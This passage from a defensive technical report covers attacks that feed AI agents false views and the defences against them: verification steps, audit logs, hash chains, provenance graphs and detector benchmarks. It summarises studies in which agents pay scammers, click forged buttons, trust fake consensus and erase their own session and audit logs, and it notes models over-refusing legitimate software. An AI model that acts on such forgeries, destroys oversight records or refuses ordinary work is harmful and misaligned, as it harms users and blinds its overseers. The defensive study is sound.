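| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | Not reported |

Llama-3 hardly used its tools, so its 5.6% is not evidence of resistance. Only 8 of its 450 runs both opened a paper and followed its references, and 7 of those 8 entered a trap.

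### Whether resistance to one attack predicts resistance to the other

Zhan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which attacks of one family would succeed, then applied it to the other family. It did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on false results, and also on traps after accounting for Llama-3's inactivity. Among the newer models, the two with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps. Ten models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, and the statistical test measured which features of a run predict success, not which models are generally robust.

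Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts of all ten models but still entered 58% of the traps, so a vendor's score on poisoned search results is weak evidence of how often its agent will get stuck.

### Agents rarely look for a second source

Giving an agent access to other sources may not be enough. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The six models tested completed the harmful step in between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of episodes. Across all six, agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access.

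When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. But agents running on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash never consulted other websites in 100 episodes, even though the researchers had told them they could. The software around the agent should therefore start the check itself when a payment is about to go out.

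Many deceived agents that had expressed a concern cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval of an unexpected fee. A $50 budget lets the agent spend up to that amount on the user's purchase, but it isn't evidence that a fee is genuine.

### The procedure

Schlichtkrull outlines a sequence for agents based on automated fact-checking: choose the claims, find evidence, judge the sources, decide, and explain the decision to the user. For an agent about to do something costly, it might work like this:

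1. List the claims the action depends on. For a payment, these are usually who will receive the money, why it is due and how much is owed. The software can ignore the rest of the page.
2. For each claim, choose a source that the attacker doesn't control. Find it without using links, phone numbers or search terms from the suspect page. Records made before the page or message arrived are especially useful.
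3. Compare the exact claim with the source. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) shows that search agents can take a true answer to a nearby question and apply it to the user's question without checking the details. The product, version, country and date all have to match.
4. If the source confirms the claim, continue. If it contradicts the claim, stop and show the user both versions. If it has no answer, treat the claim as unconfirmed and ask the user before any action that is hard to undo.

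An attacker can invent a company or a library that nobody else has written about, so the agent mustn't treat a claim as confirmed just because no source contradicts it. For a low-stakes task, such as drafting a summary, the agent can include the claim and mark it as unconfirmed.

### A payment request from a documentation page

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an error, and the agent finds a page like the one Zscaler described. The agent tries to pay $3 for a licence key. The software holds the payment and checks three claims.

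| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The project needs this library | The project's list of required libraries, as it stood before the task | The library isn't on the list |
| The library needs a paid key | The library's public code repository | Agrees, but the same person published the page |
| The payee is a legitimate supplier | The company's list of approved suppliers | No entry |

The project's own list of libraries contradicts the reason for the payment. The check has to use the version from before the agent read the page, because the agent may have just installed the library on the page's advice. The repository's match with the page is not evidence here, because Zscaler traced ten GitHub repositories to this attacker, each linked to a similar website. The supplier list has no relevant entry, which isn't enough to justify releasing money.

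The software therefore cancels the payment and shows the user the amount, the page the request came from and the result of each check. A legitimate commercial library would probably also fail the last check the first time someone bought it. The user could then find the supplier's site independently and approve the supplier once.

For the hacked supplier mailbox, the obvious check is to compare the account number in the message with the one on invoices the company has already paid. Suppliers do change banks, so a difference doesn't prove fraud. Someone should phone the supplier on a number the company had on file before the message arrived.

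### When several sources are really one

Checking who controls a set of sources is a better test than counting them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false pages among real search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology, then measured how often 13 models recommended the attacker's product or service. On average, a single page made to look like an institution's succeeded 14.2% of the time. Three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time, and three that cited one another 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted the apparent consensus in 72.7% of cases.

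Attacks succeeded more often when they used a larger number of different-looking sources. Repeating one source had little effect, so attackers have good reason to vary the source names.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims from news reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of claims that rested on one report. It accepted 71% when it saw three copies under the names of three outlets, and none when all three copies carried one outlet's name. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate didn't change significantly with the number of copies or outlets, but the model rejected every claim, including true ones, when a note explained that the copies had one source. Removing duplicates before a model reads the reports is probably safer than adding a warning.

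*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines independence by tracing each piece of evidence back to its original sources, or roots. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of accepted roots behind two pieces of evidence, they are independent only if

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \quad R_v \neq \varnothing, \quad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing.$$

Each piece must have at least one accepted root, and the two pieces must share none. Three articles that rewrite the same press release share one root and count once. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which two reporters who each gathered facts at the same event count as independent.

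An attacker who writes three unrelated-looking sites from scratch can pass a test that only checks whether sites share an original source. Protection then depends on which original sources the policy accepts. For a payment, a short list of official registers, known suppliers and the user's own records is better than any number of unfamiliar websites.

Two search products may return the same planted pages if they use the same index. Asking other agents has a similar weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may supply much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, document collection or upstream tool. A checker that fetches its comparison page through a cloaked site may also get the same false version as the agent.

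### Tools that return false results

A malicious tool can return wrong answers in a valid format. *MCPShield* (2026) includes a test server whose weather tool shifts the temperatures it reports. Another server offers benign tools at first, then switches to malicious ones between the 5th and 15th call. A short trial before installation would miss the switch, so checks have to continue during use.

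Descriptions are an unreliable guide to what tools do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found a mismatch between description and code in 9.93% of the tools it examined. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but the model can't see the code and has to rely on the description. A marketplace listing isn't an independent check either. *MCP-Flow* (2025) identified no marketplace with an explicit mechanism for detecting malicious servers.

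To check a number, the software can send the same question to a tool from another operator and set a tolerance for the difference between the answers. Two weather services may differ by a degree or two, but a steady gap of eight degrees needs an explanation. The tools must also get their data from different sources, since two weather apps may resell the same forecast.

A check can repeat an error if its query uses data from the source being checked. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that replies from one MCP server can influence calls to another without any record of where the data came from. Suppose a compromised search tool returns the wrong supplier number, and the agent looks up that number in the company's uncompromised database. The database returns an accurate record for the wrong supplier, which looks like confirmation. The lookup should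 start from the supplier's name in the user's request.

### What checking costs

In *ScamWorld*, agents averaged between 2.6 and 3.5 actions per task, so two extra lookups would lengthen a typical task by more than half. That is too much for every statement on every page but reasonable before a payment, an installation or a change of bank details. Checking local records adds the least work, because it needs no search and no extra model call.

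Adding a one-sentence warning to check for scams takes even less effort. In Wu and colleagues' tests on three models, it reduced deception by 24 percentage points and the completion of legitimate tasks by 3. The benefit might be smaller on real sites, because the researchers put a sign of fraud on every scam site before the final step.

General suspicion can disrupt ordinary work much more. When Zhan and colleagues told agents to scrutinise tool replies, the structural traps stopped working and the success rate of false content fell from 41% to 14%, but the agents completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, down from 83%. Chen, Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked models about add-on skills for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in their main test, rejected the genuine agent framework OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases where there was no attack.

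Specific evidence works better, if the agent has it. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and asked whether to include each in a summary for the user. The models included 88.6% on average. When he added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source, the rate fell to between 0% and 31.7%, depending on the model. He wrote the refutations himself, so the test measures how models use good evidence but not whether they can find it. By his account, the best automated fact-checkers of the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. A verdict from such a system may justify asking the user, but it is too unreliable to be the only basis for releasing a payment.

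### Claims with no second source

Sometimes only the person making a claim knows whether it is true, such as a seller who says an item is in stock or a colleague who reports what was agreed in a private meeting. A promise, such as the ticket refund, can't be checked when it is made. At most, the software can look up whether the seller has kept earlier promises.

Other claims are too new to check against an independent source. After an earthquake, a user may want to donate within hours, before anyone has written about the new charities. Charity fraud was the most successful category in Schlichtkrull's test, with 99.5% of the fake appeals reaching the user's summary. An agent could suggest an established charity listed in an official register, without having to determine whether the new one is real.

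When the agent can't confirm a seller's claim independently, it can reduce what the user stands to lose. It can pay a small deposit, use a payment method that allows refunds, or wait for the goods before it pays the balance. If the seller insists on an immediate, irreversible transfer, the agent should tell the user that it found no independent source to confirm the claim and let the user decide.

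## Monitor the run and keep a record of what the agent was shown

Investigating a seller's false promise or an order that nobody meant to place requires an audit record of what the agent saw, with more detail than most logs contain. Automatic monitors can use the same record to raise an alarm during the run, but many of them look for an agent that has abandoned its task, and a deceived agent is usually still working on it.

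### What to record at each step

*Tactile* (2026) describes a software layer through which agents operate desktop programs, and says such systems should record what the agent observed, selected, executed and verified. An investigator who suspects that the agent was shown a false environment needs somewhat more detail.

| Field | Question it answers | Ordinary endpoint and application logs |
|---|---|---|
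| Raw observation and its hash | What did the page, screen or tool present, and has the saved copy changed since? | Missing |
| Version passed to the model | Did a converter, summary or filter alter the content? | Missing |
| Origin of each piece of data | Who could have written it? | Partly, in the service that stores the data |
| Model's stated reason | How did the model explain the step? | Missing |
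| Requested action, with all its values | What did the model ask the software to do? | Missing |
| Element, file or account reached | Where did the action land? | Partly (a shop logs the order but not the button) |
| Resulting state | What changed? | Usually present |
| Agent or user | Who acted? | Missing if both use the same session |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The record needs to include both the raw observation and the version passed to the model because some deceptions arise when the first is converted into the second. For example, in the borrowed-button attack, the forged entry looks like a button only in the page summary.

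The model's stated reason is worth keeping, even though it may be wrong, because it shows which mistake the model made, as long as the software takes the other fields from its own data or from the browser. Each step also needs an identifier that appears in every log that records the step. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which nobody can tell whether a person approved an email, because the email lacks this identifier and a server has lost its log for the relevant hour.

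*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists fields for such a record, drawn from earlier work on compliance, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action and the result of each policy check. It adds that the software should write each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. This matters especially for web pages, because the attacker may delete the false review before anyone looks.

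### Connecting a model's decision to system events

Many agents already keep a trajectory log, a running list of observations and actions. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) notes that these logs record broad operations, such as searching a knowledge base, but not which function calls in the program carried them out. An analyst can therefore trace an incident to one stage of the agent's work but may not find the code responsible.

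Endpoint software can follow a file from one process to another, but *HANSARD* (2026) argues that influence in an agent passes through ordinary language, which leaves no connection for the operating system to observe. If a false sentence in a web page leads the agent to send a file, endpoint logs might show a page download and an upload, with nothing to link them.

*AgentSight* (2025) tries to close this gap with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and records the agent's system calls, so an analyst can view a model's reply alongside the commands that followed. *AgentLoupe* (2026) proposes causal labels that stay in the kernel. This kind of tracing is most useful for coding agents, which start many processes, and least useful for clicks inside an open browser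 tab.

These monitors can also miss some of what an agent does. The monitor in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* at first watched only one process, so it could miss actions the agent took through child processes or containers. The researchers had to add filters for every system call that creates a process and for Docker, the program that starts the containers.

### Match every tool result to a real call

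Some false data creates a contradiction that ordinary code can find. If an agent relies on a real tool result, the software's own log will contain the call that produced it. In the forged code review, the log contains no such call.

The check could run just before the merge:

1. Look up the identifier of the latest version of the code in the pull request.
2. Search the runtime's log for a completed call that fetched the code of this request at that version.
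3. Confirm that the hash of the logged output matches the text the model received.
4. If any of this fails, hold the merge, fetch the code and have the agent review it again.

This procedure is an inference from how the attack works. Choi and colleagues didn't test it, and no other published work seems to have tried it on their attack. It should work however convincing the forgery is, because the attacker can write in the description but not in the log. An honest review could still fail step 2 if the agent read the code another way, such as by copying the whole project and opening the files, so the rule has to list every tool whose use counts as reading the code.

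A more general version gives each tool result a receipt. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime carries out each call and signs a receipt listing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. The model never has the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) writes its receipts in a separate process and has no function that signs the model's prose or untrusted text from a tool.

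The software can require the model to cite a receipt for every result it uses. A model deceived by the fake code review would have to cite a receipt that doesn't exist, or cite the receipt for reading the description, and that receipt names the wrong tool. The signature matters mainly when the receipts leave the machine, because a check inside the agent's own software only needs to look up the call in the log.

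A valid receipt, like a signature on a tool message, doesn't guarantee that its contents are true. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) goes a little further by tying each of the agent's claims to a hash, a position and a quotation in the tool's output. A parser could then look up which field contains that position and find that the words attributed to a maintainer come from the body of somebody else's comment. The paper's receipts don't seem to include this lookup, but it wouldn't need a model.

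### AegisUI and interfaces that pass format checks

Some agents also build interfaces for people. The agent sends a structured description of buttons, forms and data displays, and a program on the user's device draws it. A format check can confirm that every button has a label and an action, but not that the action matches the label. Examples in *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) include an "Approve" button whose hidden action deletes an account and a dashboard display that takes its numbers from an internal salary field.

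Their detector, published in March 2026, examines the description before the user's device draws it. They generated 3,000 harmless descriptions for booking, shopping, analytics, forms and workflow approval, then altered harmless descriptions to make 1,000 malicious ones. All 4,000 pass the format check.

| Attack | Examples | What changes | How well the best detector did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Approval comes before the required input | Middling |
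| Phishing | 232 | Extra fields ask for passwords or card details | Reliable |
| Data leakage | 228 | A display uses a sensitive internal source | Good, unless the source has an innocuous name |
| Manipulative interface | 207 | A harmless label hides a destructive action | Worst |
| Layout abuse | 75 | Many extra layers and filler components | Caught all in the test |

The software turns each description into 18 numbers. Eight describe its structure, such as the number of components and how deeply they nest. Five concern wording, three links to data, and two timing. One of the wording numbers is the count of harmless labels on risky actions divided by the number of components.

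Uddin and Hajira compared three detectors on 800 descriptions held back from training, 200 of them malicious. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses malicious descriptions or raises false alarms.

| Detector | What it learns from | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Unlabelled examples | 87 | 28 | 0.552 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless examples only | 147 | 39 | 0.762 |
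| Random Forest | Labelled harmless and malicious examples | 148 | 3 | 0.843 |

The count of 28 false alarms can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild harmless examples, then flags anything it rebuilds badly. Uddin and Hajira consider it the most practical of the three for a new system, which has no past attacks to learn from.

All three did badly when an attack changed only one or two components. If one button in a description of 20 components is mislabelled, the mismatch score is only 0.05 because it is averaged over all the components. Scoring each button separately would show a complete mismatch for that button, and Uddin and Hajira suggest detectors that work on individual components for the same reason.

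The synthetic data probably makes the results look too good. The attack generator connects displays to sources with names such as "user_ssn" and "auth_secret", and one of the detector's features checks for "ssn" and "secret". The salary field in the paper's opening example contains none of the keywords the paper mentions. Random Forest scored 0.772 using structure alone, which means that much of its success comes from attacks that change the size or shape of the interface. The data has only ten component types, and nobody tried to evade the detector. With 200 malicious examples, the best detector's 74% detection rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points from chance alone.

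AegisUI protects the person who reads the agent's screen, such as a manager who approves a payment. The same check could run on a generated interface before another agent reads it, although Uddin and Hajira don't test this.

### Detectors that look for unusual steps

Other detectors examine the sequence of steps in a run. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first turned each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists and looked for unusual averages. F1 stayed below 0.70 because the normal steps diluted the bad one, much as the other components do in AegisUI. Training a model to judge whether a run fits its task raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model performed poorly on runs in other formats and ignored the order of the steps. The paper then moves to a detector that accounts for order.

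*TrajAD* (2026) checks a run as it happens and stops the run before the next step if the current one looks wrong. It reports that general-purpose models struggle to tell faulty runs from normal ones, and even more to identify the faulty step. Its specially trained detector did better at both.

A deceived run contains little that these detectors can flag, because many attacks on the agent's view change only one value, such as an account number, and leave the steps and their order unchanged. A detector that compares values with past runs could flag a new payee, but it would also flag every legitimate new payee.

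### Why a monitor of intent sees nothing wrong

*AgentTracer* (2026) analyzes an agent's logs after an attack. It links the tool calls in a graph, looks for calls that depart from what the user wanted, and traces them back to the text that caused them. This suits instruction injection, but in the borrowed-button attack every call fits the user's request for a summary of reviews, so there is no departure to trace. The guard model AlignmentCheck missed most agent data injection attacks for the same reason.

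Another approach tests what caused an action. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that a monitor should check whether a suspicious text determined the agent's next tool call, rather than judge its wording. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, does this by rerunning the model after a tool result arrives. It tests up to four conditions, without real effects, and measures how often the model still chooses an action. In these reruns, it can replace the user's request with a fixed neutral one, clean the tool result, or do both.

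The table applies this design to two attacks on an agent that has to send Alice a report. The outcomes are predictions from the logic of the test and assume that cleaning removes commands but leaves ordinary data alone.

| Replay | Email orders the agent to forward private files | Email contains a false address for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Original request and email | Forwards the files | Sends the report to the false address |
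| Neutral request, original email | Still forwards the files | Sends nothing |
| Original request, cleaned email | Sends Alice the report | Sends the report to the false address |
| Neutral request, cleaned email | Does nothing harmful | Sends nothing |

The file forwarding stands out because the agent does it even when the user hasn't asked for anything, and stops once cleaning removes the command. The agent sends the report only when the user asks, and still does so after the cleaning, as expected of a legitimate action.

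Replay can still help if it removes the suspect data instead of just the commands, and compares the values in each call. Without the forged record, the agent would use Alice's real address or say that it couldn't find one. This change would show that the record determined the address, but not that the address is false, because removing a genuine record would also change the call. Replay is therefore better suited to investigating an observation that somebody already suspects than to constant monitoring. It also adds model calls at every step where a monitor uses it.

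### Provenance graphs

A chronological log shows that the agent read a page and later made a payment, but not whether the account number came from that page. To trace such links, *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends turning logs into graphs, with a node for each event and an arrow for each influence from one event to another.

*Agent-Sentry* builds such a graph from tool calls. An arrow runs from one call to another when the first supplied a value for the second, and the arrow's label names the value. If the software can't match a value to any source, it treats the source as hostile. The system also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For an input value with the set of sources $s$, the depth is

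$$d(s) = \max_{c \in s} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ used a trusted tool} \\ 1 + \max_{a} d(s_a) & \text{if } c \text{ used an untrusted tool,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the set of sources behind each input $a$ of the call $c$. Suppose the user gives the agent a web address, the agent finds a link on that page, follows it and takes an account number from the second page. The number has a depth of 2, so an investigator has two pages to examine.

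The graph traces the value to the call that supplied it, but that isn't always precise enough. A mail tool returns the real sender and the forged one in the same reply, so both have the same source in the graph. The investigator needs the saved reply to see which field the address came from.

### From an unwanted purchase back to a false button

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise the reviews of some headphones, and an hour later she finds an order for them that she never wanted. This example follows the borrowed-button attack and assumes that the agent must state the label of each element it clicks.

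| Where the investigator looks | What is there | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's order history | An order at 14:32:07, in the user's session | A billing error |
| Agent or user | The agent's software sent the click | A purchase by the user |
| Requested action and reason | Click "Read More", element 3, to see the rest of a review | A decision by the model to buy |
| Element reached | "Buy Now" | A harmless click |
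| Version passed to the model | Two entries with the number 3, "Buy Now" and "Read More" | A button that changed during the model's thinking time |
| Raw page | One button, "Buy Now"; the other entry is text inside a review | A fault in how the software numbered the buttons |
| Origin of the text | A review from an account opened the day before | A false button made by the shop |

With only the shop's own records, the investigation would have ended at the first row, a valid click from a logged-in customer. If the summary had instead contained only the correct label, and a different app had been in front when the click arrived, the investigator would have suspected Action Rebinding. If the saved page had differed from the one an ordinary browser received, the investigator would have suspected cloaking.

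The investigator can then test the explanation by replaying the saved context on the same version of the model, with every tool disconnected. Some runs include the false line and others omit it. If the model selects element 3 in nine of ten runs with the line and in none of ten without it, the line almost certainly caused the click. Each version of the context needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same input. The record should include the model's version and settings so that the investigator can replicate them, but the test may become impossible once the supplier retires that version.

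The investigator should also search other runs for the same text, since one review can deceive every agent that reads the page.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which examines the traces left by the personal agent OpenClaw, follows each important action back through the transcript in a similar way. It sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. The headphone purchase fits none of these categories well, because the user gave a clear instruction and the agent tried to follow it, but a third party chose the purchase. An incident report that used only these categories would probably blame the agent or its user for the attacker's choice.

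### Keep the log out of the agent's reach

A deceived agent may be able to delete the evidence. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested this in 2026 on four open-source personal agents running on the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In one test, someone who could message the agent told it to erase the contents of its session log. In the other, an add-on skill tried to defeat the agent's security audit. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

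| Test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the session log | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Defeat the security audit | Succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |

The paper describes the second test both as exploiting gaps in what the audit looks for and as deleting the audit log. It also says that OpenClaw's audit missed a dangerous function call if there was a line break before the parentheses.

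A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the log test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both OpenClaw and IronClaw still erased their logs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, IronClaw did but OpenClaw didn't. Nanobot may have resisted partly because the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

The remedy is to let only the runtime write to the log, and to use storage that accepts new entries but not changes to old ones. Most agents instead keep a simple text file that a malicious skill can overwrite. It is safer still to send each entry to another machine straight away. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps its log off the agent's host and links the entries in a hash chain. Entry $i$, with content $r_i$, has the hash

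$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1}, i, r_i).$$

Because each hash includes the one before, changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all the hashes, so the system also makes the latest hash available for storage elsewhere. Chaining takes little time. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each, far less time than an agent spends waiting for its model.

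### An intact log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects only what was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts its log entries and makes them tamper-evident, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao illustrates the consequence with an invented agent that sends emails for a firm. The agent's log is signed, has an unbroken chain, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which of these happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each message.

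If two runs differ only by one forbidden action, and the agent's software leaves that action out of its log, the logs are identical. No rule that reads only the log can then correctly confirm that every action was allowed. Signatures don't help, because they are valid in both runs. Confirmation needs a record, written by something other than the agent's software, that would have shown the extra action. Proving a single violation is easier. For an action that needed approval, it requires proof that the agent took the action and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it.

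The tool-log check is limited for the same reason. The log must be complete for a missing code-review entry to prove that the agent never fetched the code. If the log was lost or cut short, the software should fetch the code again instead of reporting anyone.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested how well people and models can judge such records. In all 16 agent frameworks it examined, only the software that drives the agent wrote the record. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Comparing the record with a separate ledger in both directions revealed omissions and additions. In a test from the same project, Zhao reports, a hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

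The ledger in *Hearsay* stores what passes between the agent's software and the model, which is where an investigator would look for a false entry in a page summary. An organisation could keep a similar record by routing the agent's requests to the model through its own server. That record would include the version of the page passed to the model, but not the original page or the element that received the click. Those would have to come from the browser or operating system.

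### The cost of keeping screenshots

Text logs are small, but screenshots take much more storage. If a screenshot takes 500 kilobytes, an agent that takes 2,000 steps a day produces about 1 gigabyte a day, or 90 gigabytes over three months. A fleet of 100 such agents would need 9 terabytes. The software can use hashes to store identical screenshots only once, but a clock in the corner is enough to make two screenshots differ. Heavy compression is a poor way to save space because it may remove the faint text that deceived the agent.

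Privacy is usually the harder problem. A screenshot can include passwords, medical details, card numbers and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Stored screenshots are valuable to thieves and may show administrators more of employees' work than they should see. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends that agents log selectively and that operators restrict who can read the logs.

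The system can delete old content without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The remaining record proves that a decision took place and shows its outcome, but no longer contains the false page. A plain hash can also reveal short secrets, since anyone who has the hash of a six-digit code can try all one million possibilities. A hash that requires a secret key avoids this.

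Retention periods should depend on how long an observation can keep causing harm. If an agent saves a false address for a colleague in its long-term memory, it may not use the address for months. The software should keep the text the address came from for as long as the memory exists, even if it deletes most screenshots after a few weeks. A team could keep the full observation longer for payments and other steps that are hard to undo, and keep only the text for other steps.

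### What current standards and monitoring products cover

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. According to Zhao, the recording requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute about what an agent did. In September 2026, a more detailed international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was in its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

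A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a draft on managing the identity of AI agents. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the values that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to click, but not which element it chose, and the investigation of the headphones would stop there. The security project OWASP asks for those values to be logged in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for agents.

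Older security standards cover how to protect the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites NIST SP 800-53, a US standards agency catalogue of security controls that calls for protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion.

Developers can also use commercial tracing services such as LangSmith and Langfuse, or name their log fields according to the generative AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, an open standard. These traces generally contain what the agent's own software sent, so they have the single-writer weakness that *Hearsay* found. If developers leave out message contents to protect privacy, the investigator has a list of model calls without the text that deceived the model.

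A buyer can test a monitoring product with a harmless forgery. The buyer puts a review containing a fake button on a test page, has the agent read the page and click, then asks the vendor to use only the product's records to find what caused the click. The vendor should be able to show the review as the page contained it, the same text as the model received it, and the real button the agent clicked.

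## Measure what a detector catches and what it costs

A tester can use one harmless forgery to check whether a product keeps the right records. Measuring how often the product's detector would catch an attack or interrupt legitimate work requires many attacks of each kind, a harmless counterpart for each, and the same agent, model and settings that the organisation will use. Using the same model matters because an attack tuned to one model can miss another. For example, a window placed to catch Claude's clicks caught none of Qwen's.

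### Pair each attack with a harmless case

Harmless cases that resemble the attacks show whether a detector can tell the two apart.

| Kind of false view | Attack | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Content a person doesn't see | A hidden line gives a different account number | A closed menu contains the shop's real account number |
| Data the model misreads | A review contains a forged button entry | A bug report contains pasted program output |
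| A screen that changes | Another window covers the button before the click | An advertisement refreshes beside the button |
| A false source | A thief emails new bank details from a supplier's mailbox | The supplier really has changed banks |

Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *DIBench*, built paired tests for phone agents that have to choose among options, such as the cheapest hotel. The set has 1,000 clean cases and 36,672 altered ones. Each altered case keeps the task, the options and the earlier context of its clean partner, and changes only what the screen shows. The attack succeeds if

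$$\hat{c}(x_a) = g \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{c}(x_b) \neq g,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the agent's choice, $x_a$ the altered case, $x_b$ its clean partner and $g$ the option the attacker is promoting. Without the second condition, the attack would get credit for choices the agent would have made anyway. Of the nine mobile test sets that Hu and colleagues compare, including their own, only three use pairs.

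*Passing the Test You Trained On* describes a way to produce both harmless and injected tool replies without running a model. Public benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Ordinary software replays those calls to collect harmless replies. It then plants an attack in the simulated data, replays the same calls and labels any reply that has changed as injected. For screens, *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents under ordinary interface noise, could provide harmless interruptions.

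### Keep the scores separate

A single accuracy figure hides the trade-offs, so a test should report at least four results:

- **Detection:** the share of falsified observations that raise an alarm, for each kind of false view.
- **False alarms:** the share of harmless steps that raise one, and the share of ordinary tasks that these alarms interrupt.
- **Delay:** the time the detector adds to each step, and how often its alarm arrives before the action does.
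- **Benign utility:** the agent's score on ordinary tasks with the detector on and with it off.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* tests fifteen text detectors and two general models acting as judges on tool replies from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code answers. In the table, the false alarm columns use each detector's default setting. The detection columns use a setting adjusted for each test set so that 1% of its harmless items raise an alarm.

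| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo replies | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

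A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, but PIGuard flagged even a plain confirmation that a password had changed. Its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA items, although not the attacks used in this test. False alarm rates on ordinary prose also failed to predict those on tool replies. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench replies. The two agent benchmarks agreed fairly well on which detectors raise too many false alarms. Testing a detector on an organisation's own tool replies should therefore give a useful estimate of its false alarm rate, even if the organisation's sample of attacks is poor.

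All these attacks were instruction injections, so the detection columns don't measure how well detectors catch forged data. *WAInjectBench* (2025) shows that detection rates for web agents can vary so much by attack type that an average would hide the differences. Text detectors caught nearly all the interface text with explicit instructions from two attack methods, but only 0% to 8% of several other types, including image captions and interface text that contained no explicit instruction.

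### A failed attack may not be a detected attack

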